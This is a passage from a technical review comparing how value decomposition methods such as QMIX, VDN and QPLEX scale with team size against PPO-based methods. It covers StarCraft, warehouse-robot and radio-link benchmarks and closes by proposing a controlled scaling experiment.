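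Baisero and colleagues ran VDN, QMIX and QPLEX on the nine SMACv2 maps with equal armies. QMIX often learned quickly at first but ended below the best methods on six maps. Two of these had 5 agents per team, two had 10 and two had 20, so QMIX showed no sign of falling further behind as the team grew.

Results for QPLEX differ between the two SMACv2 studies. Ellis and colleagues found it weaker than QMIX, especially with 20 agents, while Baisero and colleagues found that it did very well on all three 20-agent maps. Both studies trained for 10 million steps, but Ellis and colleagues compared win rates from three runs, while Baisero and colleagues mainly compared returns from five.

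Baisero and colleagues also tested their own method, which adds a correction to VDN's sum:

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i Q_i + w(s, \mathbf{a}) \sum_i \big(Q_i - \max_{a_i'} Q_i\big) + b(s), \qquad w > -1$$

The correction lets the team value depend on combinations of actions. During training, however, no gradient passes through the second sum, so the derivative of the team value with respect to each $Q_i$ is 1, as in VDN, and every agent gets the same credit at each step. This method did at least as well as QPLEX on all nine maps, and with 20 Protoss units its mixer had 138,000 parameters, compared with 882,000 for QPLEX. A more flexible team value can apparently help in teams of up to 20 even when the mixer does not distinguish between agents.

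### Warehouse robots

Allman and colleagues report that QMIX's return was 55% lower with six robots than with two (1.45 versus 3.25), although the larger team trained for twice as many steps. The return per robot fell from 1.6 to 0.24. They conclude that warehouses with 50 or more robots will need a hierarchy of controllers.

The map also grew, from "tiny" to "small" to "medium", so the result does not show that team size was the cause. In a larger warehouse each delivery takes longer, and robots that explore at random are less likely to complete one. Two robots acting at random earned 0.05 on the tiny map, while four earned 0.02 on the small map.

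Papoudakis and colleagues varied the number of robots and the map size separately. On the tiny map, MAPPO's return rose from 21.2 with two robots to 49.4 with four. With four robots on the larger "small" map, it fell to 27.0. IPPO's returns also rose with more robots and fell on the larger map. QMIX's returns were too close to zero to show any trend.

A food-collecting game shows the effect of the map even more clearly. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained three agents to collect two items of food. QMIX scored 0.94 on an 8 × 8 grid and 0.00 on a 9 × 9 grid, with the same team size and sight range.

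The warehouse studies also conflict on which method is better. Allman and colleagues found that QMIX scored 8.5 times as high as IPPO with two robots. But their IPPO scored only 0.38, while the IPPO of Papoudakis and colleagues, trained for eight times as long, scored 20.2 with two robots on the tiny map. The gap Allman and colleagues found therefore reflects poor IPPO training more than the merits of value decomposition. They did the work as a student course project, which they say is not a formal research publication, and they don't state how many runs each score comes from.

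They found that QMIX learned nothing in 2 million steps with the default exploration schedule, which phases out most random actions over 50,000 steps. It learned to deliver shelves when they extended the schedule to 5 million steps, trained for longer, and enlarged the batches and the replay buffer. Longer training alone may not be enough. Papadopoulos and colleagues kept the default settings and trained QMIX for 40 million steps on a harder version of the tiny warehouse. It earned no reward with either two or four robots.

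### Does value decomposition fall behind?

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that value decomposition methods tend to settle on poor policies as the number of agents increases, and that they fall well behind actor-critic methods. Their results support this more clearly for QPLEX than for QMIX.

Returns in Spread are negative, so a smaller penalty is better. QMIX's penalty was 32% larger than MAPPO's with four agents and 33% larger with five, but the relative gap narrowed to 8% with eight. QPLEX had a smaller penalty than MAPPO with four and five agents but more than twice MAPPO's with eight, where QPLEX's results varied widely between runs.

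The Pressure Plate results fit the conclusion better. QMIX's penalty was about one and a half times MAPPO's with four agents and seven times with six. But larger versions of this task also have more rooms to unlock, so the agents depend on a longer chain of teammates. QMIX's sharp drop in performance between four and six agents looks more like an effect of this interdependence than of team size.

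*PairVDN* (2025) also compares methods on a task called Box Jump. All methods performed similarly with 8 agents. With 16, QMIX became unstable and independent Q-learning stopped working, but VDN still learned. If this result holds up, QMIX's learned mixer caused the instability, and VDN's plain sum avoided it. The experiment tested a rival method that assigns values to pairs of agents, so QMIX may have received less tuning.

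### Radio links with 4, 8 and 16 agents

The study by Wang and colleagues comes closest to a controlled scaling test. They normalised the scores, tuned every method for each group of tasks, and changed one feature of the task at a time.

In the simplest version, four agents make one choice with the vehicles in fixed positions. All methods came close to the optimum, but the value decomposition methods, VDN and QMIX, coordinated better. They found the best joint action in 91% of runs, compared with 68% for independent Q-learning and about half for the actor-critic methods.

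When vehicle positions were fixed, QMIX's score fell from 0.91 with four agents to 0.83 with 16 agents, longer episodes and changing radio conditions, while IPPO's fell from 0.98 to 0.95. Both lost much more when one policy had to work for thousands of different vehicle positions. QMIX then fell from 0.86 with four agents to 0.38 with 16, while IPPO fell only from 0.95 to 0.85. The difficulty came from combining a large team with varied situations.

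The problem seems to affect Q-learning in general, since independent Q-learning, which has no mixer, fell almost identically, from 0.84 to 0.35. The monotonic constraint is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although it could plausibly hurt performance here because the best channel for one link depends on which channels the others use. Wang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the drop: stored experience goes out of date as the other agents change, and errors in the value estimates carry over into later learning targets.

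Irrelevant information made the problem worse. In these tests every agent saw the whole state, including the interference between every pair of links, so its input grew roughly with the square of the team size. When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside an agent's local view with zeros, VDN's score with 16 agents rose from 0.35 to 0.60, while MAPPO's rose by only 0.05. Removing the zeros to shorten the input made almost no further difference, so the harm came from the content of the extra inputs rather than their number. Even with local views, VDN and QMIX remained far behind the PPO methods.

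The test favoured small teams because it always had four channels. Four agents could have one each, while 16 had to share them four to a channel, so agents depended on each other more as the team grew. The test also favoured the PPO methods, which trained on almost seven times as many steps as the value-based methods, though they used about the same computing time. The extra steps are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the PPO methods passed the value-based methods' best scores early in training.

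### Fast simulators

Simulators that run on graphics cards make much longer training practical. In the survival game from *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), IPPO with four agents completes 250 million steps, 25 times as many as in the SMACv2 studies, in 57 minutes on one card. MAPPO's return in this game falls as the number of agents rises, and it falls less when each agent receives its own reward. Cross-agent noise would produce this pattern, but some of the fall remains with individual rewards, so the shared reward can't be the only cause.

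*TABX* (2026) introduces a fast battle simulator in which MAPPO and IPPO did well in most scenarios. IPPO beat MAPPO in three scenarios, and QMIX beat independent Q-learning in several. Formanek and colleagues studied agents that learn from recorded episodes, using SMAX battles with 5, 10, 20 and 30 units. These results do not show how QMIX and the PPO methods would compare if both trained for hundreds of millions of steps in teams of more than 20.

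### Tuning and training budgets

Tuning can change a score by more than the usual difference between methods. Hu and colleagues raised QMIX's win rate by tuning it, from 0% to 100% on the corridor map and from 3% to 93% on the 3s5z_vs_3s6z map. The tuned QMIX also beat several methods meant to replace it. They adjusted the settings separately for each map. They also dropped the highest and lowest scores and reported the best median, which can hide a failed run. A carefully tuned new method would look better than QMIX with default settings even if the two were equally good.

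The effect of settings such as the exploration rate also depends on team size. If each agent explores 5% of the time, nobody explores at 77% of time steps in a team of five, 36% in a team of 20, and under 2% in a team of 80. In the largest team, almost every stored step therefore includes at least one random action, so an exploration rate that suits five agents may be far too high for 80. Hu and colleagues found that QMIX did better on hard maps when they phased out exploration over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000, but that phasing it out over a million steps could make training collapse.

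Another setting is the number of episodes that run in parallel. If the networks update after each batch of parallel episodes, then

$$\text{updates} = \frac{\text{total steps}}{\text{steps per episode} \times \text{parallel episodes}}$$

Hu and colleagues found that, for the same number of steps, QMIX learned better with fewer parallel episodes, although training took longer. With one update per batch of parallel episodes, a run of 10 million steps with 100-step episodes allows 12,500 updates if eight episodes run in parallel, but only 100 if a thousand do. Fast simulators get their speed from running many episodes at once, so default settings could put QMIX at a disadvantage on them. Performing several updates per batch would help, but the number of updates also needs tuning.

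It is also unclear whether an equal training budget should mean equal steps or equal hours. QMIX reuses stored experience, so it learns more from each step but takes longer per step. When Papadopoulos and colleagues gave all methods the same number of steps in the warehouse, QMIX took 46 hours on average and MAPPO took 12. Comparing by steps makes sense when experience is expensive to collect, as with real robots, but on a fast simulator it makes more sense to compare by hours, which favours MAPPO.

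### A clean scaling test

A better test would change the number of agents and keep everything else about the task as constant as possible. In the warehouse example, teams of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 robots could train under these conditions:

- Density stays fixed. Each robot has the same share of floor space, orders and packing stations. The stations must be spread evenly, because with a single station in the middle, the warehouse for 80 robots would be four times as wide as the one for five and each trip would be longer.
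- Interdependence stays fixed. The same share of shelves is heavy, and a heavy shelf always takes two robots to lift.
- The reward is the average per robot. Otherwise a team of 80 would earn about 16 times as much as a team of five for equally good work, and the size of the learning updates would change too.
- Each method gets the same number of tuning trials at every team size. The final runs use new random seeds, and the results include both steps and computing time.

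The score for a method with return $R$ would be

$$\frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{ref}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where $R_{\text{random}}$ is the return of random robots and $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the return of a central planner. The planner has to be equally good at every size, or the scores will drift. Wang and colleagues could search all joint actions for only four agents. For larger teams they used a quicker planner, which had come within 1.9% of the full search with four agents.

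Suppose the test compares QMIX, VDN, QPLEX, IPPO, MAPPO and independent Q-learning at five team sizes. Ten final runs for each method and size make 300 runs. Tuning each method at each size, with 20 settings and three runs per setting, adds 1,800. If each run takes an hour on one graphics card, the total is 2,100 hours, though the largest teams would need longer. For comparison, Papoudakis and colleagues used 138,916 processor hours for their final experiments alone.

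A second set of runs should keep the team at 20 robots and vary the number needed to lift a heavy shelf from one to eight. If Geng and colleagues are right, scores should fall more as that number rises than they do when the team grows from 5 to 80. Layouts and starting positions should change between episodes in both sets so the robots can't memorise their moves.

The pattern of failures would help identify the cause. If QMIX gets worse with team size but VDN does not, the learned mixer is the likely problem. If QMIX, VDN and independent Q-learning all get worse but the PPO methods do not, as happened with the radio links, the problem is Q-learning itself. Repeating the runs with a separate reward for each robot would show how much of any remaining loss comes from sharing one reward. Training until the scores level off would show whether large teams learn more slowly or end up with worse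 policies.
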